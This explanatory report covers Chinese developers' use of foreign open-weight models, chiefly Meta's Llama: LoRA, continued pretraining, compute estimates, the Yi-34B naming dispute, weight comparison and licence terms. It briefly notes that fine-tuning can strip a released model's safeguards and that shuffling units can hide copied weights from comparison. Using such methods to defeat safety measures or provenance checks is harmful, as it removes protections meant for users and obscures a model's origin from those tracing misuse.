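# How Chinese AI labs and state-linked organisations have used foreign open-weight models

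## What counts as using a foreign open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Meta, Google, Mistral AI and other Western developers have published many such models, and since 2023 Chinese companies, universities, military institutes and police bodies have downloaded, adapted and learned from them. The best known is Llama, Meta's family of language models. Many Chinese labs at first built on Llama "and its architecture", according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), but the country's leading developers did not depend on American models for long.

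"Using a foreign open-weight model" can mean building on its trained weights or copying only its design. Starting from Llama's weights saves a lab most of the cost of building a model, while copying only the design saves little of it. Some of the disagreement over how far Chinese AI has relied on American work comes from treating these two practices as one.

### Weights, architecture and base models

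A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of other numbers (matrices), and uses the result to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The numbers in those tables are the weights, also called parameters, and they hold what the model has learned. They start out random, and training adjusts them over a vast number of examples until the model predicts well.

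A model's architecture is the number of layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the architecture of the first Llama models. The version with 13 billion weights has 40 layers, each working on lists of 5,120 numbers. A competent engineer can rebuild the architecture from the paper, but not the weights, which come only from a training run or a download.

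Touvron and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama model on a trillion tokens of general text, mostly web pages. Such training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant until someone trains it further. Developers use it as the starting point for more specialised models. A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing anything else. Meta released Llama 2, the next version, without its training data or training software.

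### From running a model to copying its design

Anyone who runs a downloaded model unchanged gets all of it, including its gaps and its refusals. Running it takes no training, only a machine with enough memory. Touvron and colleagues could run the 13-billion-parameter Llama model on one graphics processor (GPU). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the requirements for two open-weight models. The larger needs a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

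Fine-tuning keeps the model and adjusts it to a task with a smaller set of examples. Adjusting every weight takes a great deal of memory, so many users take a shortcut called low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + BA

One matrix in the 13-billion-parameter Llama has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26.2 million weights. At rank 8, B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they hold 2 × 8 × 5,120 = 81,920 numbers, about 0.3% of the original. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training changes it. Afterwards the user can keep B and A in a separate file or permanently add BA into W, which lets the model run as fast as before. With GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, Hu and colleagues cut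 the file they had to save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and in their tests quality matched or beat that of full fine-tuning. The small file does nothing without the original model's weights, so anyone running a LoRA adaptation of Llama is running Llama.

Continued pretraining is a deeper form of use, in which a developer takes another's base model and resumes training it on general text, typically in a language that the original developer neglected. Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, did this within weeks of Llama's release. Llama's vocabulary had fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and each of the others had to be split into three or four tokens. They enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 49,953 tokens, which roughly halved the number of tokens needed for Chinese text. They then trained the model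 on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text (120 for an improved version), using at most 48 GPUs.

Cui and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 for this stage too, yet they trained 4.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model. This is because new tokens need new entries in the model's input and output tables, and they trained those tables in full. Based on the model's dimensions, the tables account for about 510 million of the trained weights and the LoRA matrices for about 31 million. Knowing that a team used LoRA is therefore not enough to tell how thoroughly it reworked the model.

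A developer can also borrow one part of a model. Models that handle images usually have an encoder, a smaller network that turns a picture into numbers that the language model can process. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba built its encoder by further training the published weights of SigLIP-2, a Google encoder. The language model is Alibaba's own. In the flagship version, the default encoder has about 400 million parameters, under 0.2% of the total, and the language model has 235 billion. It would be wrong to call Qwen3-VL a Google derivative, but using SigLIP-2 saved Alibaba from training an encoder from scratch.

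Distillation does not require a transfer of weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as training in which a "student" model imitates the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The teacher can be an open-weight model on the borrower's own machines or a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the servers of its developer or a partner. Distilling from a closed model, which American companies accuse Chinese labs of doing at scale, therefore does not count as using an open-weight model. A single product often combines an open-weight model with distillation from a closed one. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned their Chinese Llama, which was built on Meta's weights, on two to four million examples, some of which they had obtained by prompting OpenAI's ChatGPT.

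Developers who copy only a foreign model's architecture take the least from it, but this kind of use has caused the most confusion. In November 2023 a user of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, asked the Beijing start-up 01.AI to rename two components of its model Yi-34B so that software written for Llama 2 could load it. Some news outlets took this as a sign that 01.AI had concealed its borrowing, and The New York Times wrote in February 2024 that the company had built on Meta's technology by training it with new data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replied that the newspaper had misread the request. Component names are arbitrary, all large language models share nearly the same design, and Meta did not invent the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original 2017 design. Google researchers introduced several of them, and a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology,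 introduced Llama's method for tracking word order.

*Yi* (2024), 01.AI's own report, describes the code as "based on LLaMA's" implementation and the models as trained from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. 01.AI therefore used Meta's code and gained compatibility with the many tools that people had written for Llama. It did not use Meta's weights, although the newspaper's account implies that it did.

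### What a borrower saves

A simple estimate puts numbers on these differences. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the arithmetic operations in a training run come to about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting the operations needed to train on one token. When a model with N weights reads a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change takes about twice as many, another 4N.

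The estimate is rough. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares it with a detailed count for three Llama 2 models, which is 12% to 20% higher. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. For these, N is the number of active parameters, as in the calculations of *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, has 116.8 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active at a time. The same formula works for fine-tuning, where D is the number of tokens in the examples times the number of passes over them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses it that way and adds terms for reinforcement learning, where the model must first generate the answers it learns from.

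| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, from scratch | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² |
| Llama 65B, from scratch | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Yi-34B, from scratch | 34 billion | 3.1 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B, from scratch | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chinese Llama 13B, continued from Meta's weights | 13 billion | roughly 4 billion | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

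The token count in the last row is inferred from the 20 gigabytes of text, assuming three bytes per Chinese character and a little over half a token per character. It could easily be off by half, but Cui and colleagues would still have used far fewer operations than Meta had on the same model, somewhere near one for every 250. LoRA lowers their total a little further because it computes no corrections for the frozen weights.

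Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter model on 2,048 high-end GPUs for about 21 days. Training Yi-34B took slightly more computation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 01.AI got its model from Meta with little computation of its own.

The formula leaves out the failed experiments, data collection and cleaning, and salaries that someone also avoids by downloading a finished model. It also doesn't measure the benefit of distillation, which comes from the quality of the training examples, since the student model may need as much computation as any other model of its size.

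### Why a released model cannot be recalled

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. Users can modify the model in ways the developer never intended, and fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. The developer also cannot withdraw access. Hugging Face can take a file down, but people who already have it can pass it on, and Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that could be asked to remove it. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access after release. Licences can forbid particular uses, but NTIA considers such terms hard to enforce.

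The developer also cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, because running them sends nothing back. That privacy helps a hospital with patient records and a military institute equally. With a closed model, every request passes through a server that the provider or its partner controls, so the provider can log requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because they lack the hardware to run them, and the host may have logs even though the model's maker has none. According to NTIA, large models tend to need commercial data centres, so legal takedown requests are somewhat more effective against them than against small models.

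### The Chinese organisations involved

Private labs, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and 01.AI, build most of China's models. Universities adapt models and publish the results, and some have close ties to the state. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that six Chinese universities have relationships with state-sponsored hacking teams, ranging from recruitment to running operations.

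The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own research institutes and universities, including the Academy of Military Science. State-owned conglomerates supply its equipment. The trade publication Army Recognition, drawing on CSET's work, lists CETC (electronics), CASC (rockets and satellites) and NORINCO (land weapons) among the groups that still receive the largest share of military AI spending. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security is the main civilian intelligence service. Private contractors do some of the state's hacking.

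The line between private and state-linked organisations is blurry. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to buy from civilian firms. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. CSET counts 1,560 different winners, only 338 of which won more than one contract. It seems fair to call a company state-linked for its work under such a contract, but a stretch to apply the label to everything else it makes. The notices cover AI of every kind, so they don't measure how much foreign technology the PLA uses.

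### Kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence that one model was built from another is the developer's own documentation, such as the statement by Alibaba's engineers that their encoder began as SigLIP-2. A technical report that mentions no earlier model is much weaker evidence that none was used. If both models' weights are public, outsiders can compare them. The weights of separately trained models will not match, while subtracting Llama's matrices from those of a model fine-tuned from it with LoRA should leave a difference of very low rank, the BA of the formula. Neither method works for a model that its owner never publishes, which is probably the case for most military and police systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models in circulation as a research need.

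Academic papers can show that named people at a named institution adapted a particular model to a particular task. This is good evidence of interest and skill but weak evidence of use, because research groups everywhere build prototypes that nobody adopts.

Procurement notices are somewhat stronger evidence of use, since they show that an organisation was ready to pay. A tender may specify the model the buyer wants, and an award notice names the supplier. Neither proves that the supplier delivered a working system or that anyone used it, and the most sensitive purchases are presumably never made public.

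Providers can log individual requests from an account, but only for models that run on their own servers, and outsiders see only what the companies decide to publish. This skews the public record towards use of closed models. A provider's threat report may mention a Chinese hacking team that uses a closed American model, but if the same team runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider has logs of that use to report.

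Hacking tools that investigators recover from victims' computers fill part of that gap. Malware that relies on a language model has to contain either the model or the address of a server, and it often contains the instructions it sends to the model, so analysts can frequently tell which model the attackers chose. Identifying the attackers, which security firms call attribution, is a separate judgment based on other evidence, such as the servers they rented, the victims they picked and the code they reused. Analysts state how confident they are in that judgment.

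## Chinese developers build on Llama, 2023 to early 2024

Anyone in China could download Llama about a week after Meta announced it. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, presented the models as a help to researchers without large amounts of computing infrastructure. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, but in early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies then spread over BitTorrent, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by the release strategy.

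It is unclear how individual Chinese teams got their copies. University groups could apply to Meta like other groups, and anyone could download the leaked files by torrent. In July 2023 Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, which left little reason to use the leaked files.

Chinese developers soon adapted Llama. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) lists Chinese-Vicuna and Luotuo, which used LoRA to fit Llama to Chinese, and Chinese-LLaVA and LLaSM, which added images or speech to Llama 2. All four contain Meta's weights. Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca, by Cui and colleagues, is a well-documented example, and its results give some idea of what a team could achieve by adapting Llama.

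### Adding Chinese to Llama

The first Llama could understand some Chinese but wrote it poorly, mainly because its training data contained so little. Touvron and colleagues took 67% of the data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used a classifier to remove pages that were not in English. The Wikipedia articles they added covered 20 languages, all written in the Latin or Cyrillic script.

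The same imbalance affected the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Llama's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text. A script that is rare in the sample therefore gets few entries. The tokenizer splits any character without an entry into the bytes that encode it, usually three for a Chinese character.

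Cui and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 28-character sentence that defines artificial intelligence as a field combining computer science, psychology, philosophy and other disciplines. Llama's tokenizer splits it into 35 tokens. Twenty-five characters take one token each, three that are missing from the vocabulary take three tokens each, one per byte, and one token marks the beginning. With the enlarged vocabulary the sentence takes 16 tokens, because many whole words have their own entries. The four characters for "artificial intelligence", for example, become a single token.

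A model generates one token at a time and can process only a limited number at once. Halving the number of tokens in a Chinese text therefore roughly doubles how fast the model generates Chinese and how much of it the model can process at once. Bytes are also poor units of meaning, since the same byte appears in unrelated characters and in other scripts.

The team enlarged the vocabulary by training a separate 20,000-entry tokenizer on Chinese text and merging it with Llama's. About 2,000 entries overlapped, which left 17,953 new ones. Llama stores one row of numbers per token in its input table and another in its output table, so the team added 17,953 rows to the end of each. The original 32,000 rows kept their positions and values, so the model began training with its English abilities intact. The new rows became useful only after the model had trained on Chinese text.

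For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team first froze the layers and trained only the token tables, so that they could train the new rows without changing the rest of the model. They then added LoRA matrices to the attention layers (the parts of the model that relate each token to earlier ones) and trained those too. This two-stage procedure was less efficient, and for the models with 13 and 33 billion parameters they trained the tables and the LoRA matrices together from the start. They trained each model on a single pass through its Chinese text, using A40 graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory.

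The result was Chinese LLaMA, a base model. Fine-tuning on millions of instructions and answers turned it into an assistant, Chinese Alpaca. The name comes from Stanford University's Alpaca, a Llama-based assistant fine-tuned on only 52,000 examples.

### What the adaptation achieved

The team tested the models on C-Eval, a set of nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The table gives the base models' scores with five worked examples before each question and the assistants' scores with none, because these models did better that way.

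| C-Eval test score (%) | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| Chinese LLaMA, 20 GB of text | 33.7 | 39.5 |
| Chinese LLaMA Plus, 120 GB of text | 33.3 | – |
| Chinese Alpaca | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| Chinese Alpaca Plus | 41.5 | – |

Continued pretraining added about four points, and using six times as much text added nothing further. Fine-tuning helped more, at least in the Plus version. Small differences on this test deserve caution. The C-Eval team had measured 30.9 for the 13-billion-parameter Chinese Alpaca, but Cui and colleagues got 36.7 from the same model by changing how they posed the questions and extracted the answers. That difference is larger than the whole gain from continued pretraining.

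Much of the models' reasoning ability seems to have come from Meta's weights. In a separate test on 200 prompts, which GPT-4 graded and the team checked by hand, the 33-billion-parameter assistant scored 84.5 out of 100 on numerical reasoning and 84.0 on coding. The 13-billion-parameter Plus version was trained on six times as much Chinese text but scored only 61.5 and 67.5. One of its wrong answers was that a kilogram of cotton is lighter than a kilogram of iron. It wrote better letters and articles than the larger model, however. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model inherited its coding and reasoning from the original Llama, since these skills depend relatively little on language. The evidence is thin, with only about 20 prompts per task, but it fits the general pattern that developers get skills from the base model and have to add the language themselves.

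The adaptation also weakened the model's performance in English. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Baichuan 2*, compared Chinese Alpaca Plus with the original 13-billion-parameter Llama on English-language tests. Chinese Alpaca Plus scored 43.9 to Llama's 46.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 12.0 to Llama's 20.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers worked for Baichuan, a competing Beijing start-up, and may not have used the prompts that suited the model best. Still, models commonly lose some of their old skills when they are trained on new material.

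By June 2023, the best Chinese Alpaca model scored 41.6 on the C-Eval leaderboard, compared with 54.4 for ChatGPT and 62.7 for InternLM, a large closed model from Shanghai. A small team could thus build a usable Chinese assistant from Llama in a few months, but it would still trail the leading models.

### Labs that copied the design and trained their own weights

Companies with more money had good reasons to train their own models from scratch. They could choose a vocabulary suited to Chinese and train on as much Chinese text as they liked. They could also sell the result, which Meta's licence for the first Llama did not allow. Baichuan advertised this advantage when it released Baichuan-7B in 2023, and said openly that the model used "the same model design as LLaMA".

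Baichuan-7B closely resembles the smallest Llama, and the difference in size between them is entirely due to their vocabularies. Both models have 32 layers of width 4,096. Each layer contains four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers and three other matrices of 4,096 × 11,008. Together with a few small normalisation weights, the layers hold 6.476 billion numbers. Baichuan's vocabulary of 64,000 tokens adds two tables of 64,000 × 4,096, for a total of 7,000,559,616, exactly the parameter count Baichuan gives. With Llama's 32,000 tokens, the total is 6.74 billion, which matches the 6.7 billion in Meta's paper.

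Baichuan says it trained the model on about 1.2 trillion tokens of its own Chinese and English text. The model scored 42.8 on C-Eval, against 27.1 for the Llama model of nearly identical size and design.

In September 2023 Baichuan released Baichuan 2, which Yang and colleagues trained from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens. They used 1,024 Nvidia A800 chips, each performing more than 180 trillion operations per second. At that rate, training the 13-billion-parameter version would have taken about 13 days. The design differed from Llama's in several ways, including a different method of tracking word order in the larger model and an extra normalisation step at the output. By their measure, the new tokenizer compressed text about twice as much as Llama 2's, which still had only 32,000 entries.

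In *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), Alibaba also acknowledged adopting Llama's approach to training language models, and described Llama as widely regarded as the best open model. The report lists modifications to the architecture, but most of them, such as rotary position encoding and the SwiGLU activation function, are already part of Llama. The clearest difference is that Qwen adds constants, called biases, to the attention layers. Alibaba also used Llama's optimiser settings and its batch size of four million tokens.

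Bai and colleagues based Qwen's vocabulary on cl100k, which OpenAI had published with its tokenizer software. They added common Chinese characters and words, along with some from other languages, to reach about 152,000 entries. A vocabulary is a list of text fragments and contains none of the knowledge in a model's weights.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab, released its first general-purpose language model in late 2023. The model largely followed Llama's design, but DeepSeek trained its own weights on two trillion tokens.

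The table compares several Chinese models with the Llama models closest to them in size. The last column uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Width | Layers | Vocabulary | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32,000 | 1.0 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² |
| Baichuan-7B | 4,096 | 32 | 64,000 | 1.2 trillion | 5.0 × 10²² |
| Qwen-7B | 4,096 | 32 | about 152,000 | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
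| Llama 13B | 5,120 | 40 | 32,000 | 1.0 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² |
| Baichuan 2-13B | 5,120 | 40 | 125,696 | 2.6 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Qwen-14B | 5,120 | 40 | about 152,000 | 3.0 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 33B | 6,656 | 60 | 32,000 | 1.4 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Yi-34B | 7,168 | 60 | 64,000 | 3.1 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ |

In every row, the Chinese lab used more computation than Meta had on its nearest equivalent, and in most cases at least twice as much. The models also performed very differently from Llama. In Alibaba's tests, Qwen-14B scored 72.1 on C-Eval, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama, which has the same number of layers and the same layer width, scored 31.8. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 50.1 on C-Eval but beat Qwen-14B on the English MMLU test, 69.8 to 66.3.

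Copying Llama's design still saved developers work. Choosing a large model's design and training settings normally takes many experiments, and a bad choice can ruin an expensive training run. Meta had already shown that Llama's combination worked, and developers who copied it could also use the tools written for Llama. These savings are hard to quantify.

Some Chinese work on large models predates Llama. In *GLM*, a set of slides from Tsinghua University, Tang presents GLM as an architecture his group developed itself and first published in 2021. The group built a 130-billion-parameter version in 2022, and Touvron and colleagues name it in the Llama paper among the few comparable models with public training data.

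### The Yi-34B dispute

Yi-34B was the only Chinese model with a Llama-like design to cause an international controversy. It went straight to the top of a ranking of open models after its release in early November 2023. The investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee had founded its maker, 01.AI, only a few months earlier, and the start-up was already worth a billion dollars.

A Hugging Face user called ehartford then pointed out that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture "except for two tensors renamed". A tensor is an array of numbers, in this case a labelled set of weights. These two are used to normalise the inputs to the two halves of each layer. Llama's code calls them "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm", and 01.AI had shortened the names to "ln1" and "ln2". Each holds 7,168 weights, so across 60 layers the renamed tensors contained fewer than a million of the model's 34 billion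 weights. The user praised the model and asked 01.AI to restore the old names, which Llama software needed, before too many people adopted the model.

01.AI gave several explanations. TechNode reports that the company first told Chinese media that Yi drew on leading public results and that its design followed GPT's proven structure. Richard Lin, its open-source director, then wrote on Hugging Face that the team had renamed parts of the code for experiments and forgotten to change them back. He apologised and promised to restore the Llama names. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, the company said it had made the change to test the model fully and had not meant to hide the model's origin.

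It is hard to tell whether the renaming was innocent. It would have been a poor disguise, since all the other names stayed the same and anybody could read the code. But 01.AI had also failed to credit Llama prominently at the launch, and an anonymous entrepreneur from Hangzhou told the newspaper that open-source developers should give credit the way researchers cite papers. Hartford, the user who had raised the matter, saw nothing odd in it. He said that developers in his community often share code and ideas, and that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data.

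One participant in the Hugging Face discussion argued that Meta's licence also covers Llama's code, so a model that ran on this code would be a derivative of Llama. Others replied that the licence applies to the trained weights, and a contributor to Hugging Face's software library explained that its version of the Llama code is not subject to Meta's terms. Replying to JosephusCheung in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, 01.AI confirmed that it had explicitly used Llama's architecture but denied that this made Yi a derivative.

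The New York Times brought the dispute to a much larger audience with an article on 21 February 2024. In the opening paragraphs, the newspaper wrote that Lee had presented Yi as an alternative to Llama, but claimed that his company had built on Meta's technology. The Japan Times reprinted those paragraphs.

Meta's paper supports EleutherAI's reply that Llama's design came from published work. Touvron and colleagues credit their normalisation scheme to GPT-3, their activation function to Google's PaLM and their position encoding to GPT-Neo, which EleutherAI had built. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, also supports the reply. In the standard software library, the code for Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an option that is off by default. The code for models from Google, Mistral AI and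 the American non-profit Ai2 also differs from Llama's in only a few places. But the released models also differ in data, training and scale, according to the study.

EleutherAI added that naming conflicts are common and that it had run into them with its own early releases. It did not accuse the journalists of negligence, since reading the request correctly takes a lot of background knowledge.

EleutherAI overstated its point slightly when it wrote that Yi was no more built on Llama than on other language models, including some, such as PaLM, that nobody outside their developer had ever seen. Yi did draw on Meta's work, if modestly. 01.AI started from Meta's code, and its own report, *Yi*, published two weeks after the newspaper article, lists the changes it made. One was a less resource-intensive form of attention that Meta had used only in the largest Llama 2. Yi-34B also has the same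 number of layers and peak learning rate as the 33-billion-parameter Llama.

### What the arithmetic can settle

One way to test the rebuttal is to convert the 6.3 × 10²³ operations used to train Yi-34B into chip time and money.

01.AI had to pay to train Yi-34B itself, regardless of what it had learned from Meta's code. Meta's engineers trained the 65-billion-parameter Llama at 380 tokens per second on each GPU, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At the same number of operations per second, Yi-34B would have needed roughly 1.2 million GPU-hours, or 24 days on 2,048 GPUs. At $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, the final run alone would have cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million.

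01.AI also had to prepare Yi's training data. Its engineers started from Common Crawl and removed duplicates, spam and low-quality text in several stages. They found Chinese web pages especially difficult because so many contained pornography or gambling. 01.AI attributes Yi's performance mainly to this work. Meta had published no comparable Chinese dataset that 01.AI could have used.

However, the calculation doesn't prove that 01.AI started from random weights. The token count comes from 01.AI itself, and training one of Meta's models on another 3.1 trillion tokens would have taken the same amount of computation. But if the token count is right, Llama's weights could not have saved 01.AI most of the work, because Meta had used 2.7 × 10²³ operations to train its 33-billion-parameter model, less than half of what 01.AI then used to train Yi-34B.

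### Comparing weights

Where both models are public, their weights can show whether one descends from the other. Yi-34B has a width of 7,168. The original Llama models have widths of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192, and none of the released Llama 2 models has a width of 7,168 either. Weights from a model of one width don't fit a model of another, so Yi-34B cannot be a simple continuation of any of them. Engineers can enlarge a trained network, and 01.AI made one of its own models deeper by adding layers and continuing to train. But widening a model usually involves copying or padding parts of it, which would probably leave traces.

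Yi-6B, the smaller model in the family, is a less clear case. It has the same width and number of layers as the smallest Llama. Two of the four attention matrices in each layer are only an eighth as large as Llama's, because Yi-6B uses grouped-query attention, but other matrices have the same shape. In Baichuan-7B, every matrix inside the layers has the same shape as Llama's. For such models, one has to compare the values of the weights to tell whether they were copied from Llama.

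A simple method is to take two matrices from the same position in both models, write each out as one long list of numbers, u and v, and compute their cosine similarity:

s = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Identical matrices have a similarity of 1. Two unrelated matrices with n entries each typically have a similarity of around 1/√n. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so chance alone would produce a similarity of about 0.0002, and two separately trained models should be near that level. Fine-tuning usually shifts each weight only slightly and leaves the similarity close to 1. Long continued pretraining would lower it further, though probably not to the level of chance. A few large matrices should therefore be enough to tell a lightly adapted copy from an independent model.

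Comparing models' weights can give misleading results. Normalisation weights, such as the two tensors that 01.AI renamed, typically start at one and stay positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models. Someone could also hide a copy by shuffling it, because a Llama layer contains thousands of internal units whose order doesn't matter. If the copier rearranged the units and reordered the connecting matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but an entry-by-entry comparison wouldn't reveal the copying. A careful tester would therefore first pair up the units that resemble each other, or compare properties that reordering doesn't change, such as a matrix's singular values.

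Developers can also provide their own evidence of a model's origins. Baichuan released snapshots of Baichuan 2 from different points in its training, beginning at 200 billion tokens. A model that started from Llama's weights would resemble Llama most in the earliest snapshots, so outsiders can use them to check whether Baichuan 2 did. A different tokenizer is much weaker evidence of independence, because developers can build on Llama and still change the tokenizer, as Cui and colleagues did.

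The Yi, Baichuan and Qwen weights have been public since 2023, and no published comparison appears to have found Meta's weights in them. The developer chargoddard republished Yi as *Yi-34B-Llama*, with Llama's original tensor names restored, and it loaded in standard Llama software. This confirms that the architectures match but doesn't show where the weights came from.

### The warning to Li Qiang

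On 13 March 2024, three weeks after the New York Times article, Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. State television showed parts of a slide presentation he saw there, and the South China Morning Post reported on its contents. According to the slides, Chinese AI had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because most domestic language models were built on Llama. The slides also described Chinese-made chips as divided into dozens of incompatible families, which made it difficult to train models with 100 billion parameters reliably.

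Later accounts often treat this as a warning from BAAI. *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) attributed it to the academy's researchers, citing the South China Morning Post. But the newspaper had reported that state television did not identify the author, and that the slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up. Zhipu confirmed that it was present during the visit. The company makes the GLM models, whose architecture did not come from Llama, and it told the newspaper that it had already built a model with about 100 billion parameters. If Zhipu wrote the slides, it was describing a weakness of its competitors to a premier who could direct support to the industry, which is a reason to treat the claim with caution, though it could still be true.

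It is difficult to check whether most Chinese models of this period were built on Llama, because there seems to be no public survey of how developers built them. China had more than 200 language models at the time, of which the government had approved just over 40. The available evidence is general. The consultancy iResearch (2024) notes that developers in China and abroad used Llama as the foundation for many specialised models and for models that run on phones and other devices. NBR, an American research institute, found in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* that some of the most dynamic Chinese AI companies were using Llama 2 and Llama 3, while large platforms such as Baidu were gaining ground with their own models. Stanford HAI also dates the heavy use of Llama to the early period, before Chinese base models displaced it.

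If "built on" means containing Meta's weights, the slides may well have been right about the number of models. Adapting Llama was cheap, and many of the 200 were presumably small or specialised projects, which gain most from a finished base model. Military researchers would soon describe one such adaptation, ChatBIT. But this method counts a model fine-tuned over a weekend the same as Qwen.

If the description means sharing Llama's design, it fits Baichuan, Qwen, Yi and DeepSeek's first model, but it also fits many Western models and implies little dependence on Meta. These four developers already had the published design and could keep using it whatever Meta did next. They still needed data and a lot of computing power, so the complaint about chips in the slides was the more serious of the two for them.

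## Licences, export rules and blocked websites

Chinese developers who adapt a foreign open-weight model must comply with its licence and with their own government's rules on AI services. American export law could in principle stop them from getting the weights, but as of December 2026 it had not restricted published weights. The Chinese government imposes the tightest limit on offering foreign models to the public in China.

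### Meta's licences

Meta released the first Llama under a licence for noncommercial research. After the weights leaked as a torrent in March 2023, users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for the copies to be removed, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. People who had downloaded the torrent had never agreed to Meta's terms, so Meta could act against them only through whatever intellectual property rights it had in the weights.

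From July 2023, companies could build commercial products on Llama 2. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model. It is written to bind anyone who uses or distributes any part of Llama 2, even if they never clicked "I Accept", so a copy from another website carries the same terms.

A company needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. For Llama 2, that month was June 2023. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a way to lock out rivals and discussed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent was also well over the limit, since WeChat alone had about 1.3 billion users. Baidu's main app had 677 million, but the limit applies to all of a company's products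 combined.

A start-up that passed 700 million users after Llama 2's release would keep its rights to that model. It would have to check again for each new version, because Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* applies the same test as of Llama 3.2's release date. In China the clause affected only a handful of companies, all of which could afford to train their own models. Start-ups such as 01.AI and Baichuan were far below the limit.

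Llama 2's acceptable use policy forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as the creation of malware. Meta kept the military ban in its policies for Llama 3 and Llama 4. The more natural reading is that the ban covers anything military, but because it appears under a heading about activities that could kill or injure people, a military user might argue that a translation tool is harmless and so allowed. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, days after calling the People's Liberation Army's use of Llama unauthorised.

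The Llama 2 policy is less clear about police use, which it doesn't mention. It forbids processing sensitive personal data without the "rights and consents required by applicable laws", but a Chinese police force would presumably say that Chinese law gives it those rights. Some police projects could still break the policy's rules on harassment or discrimination.

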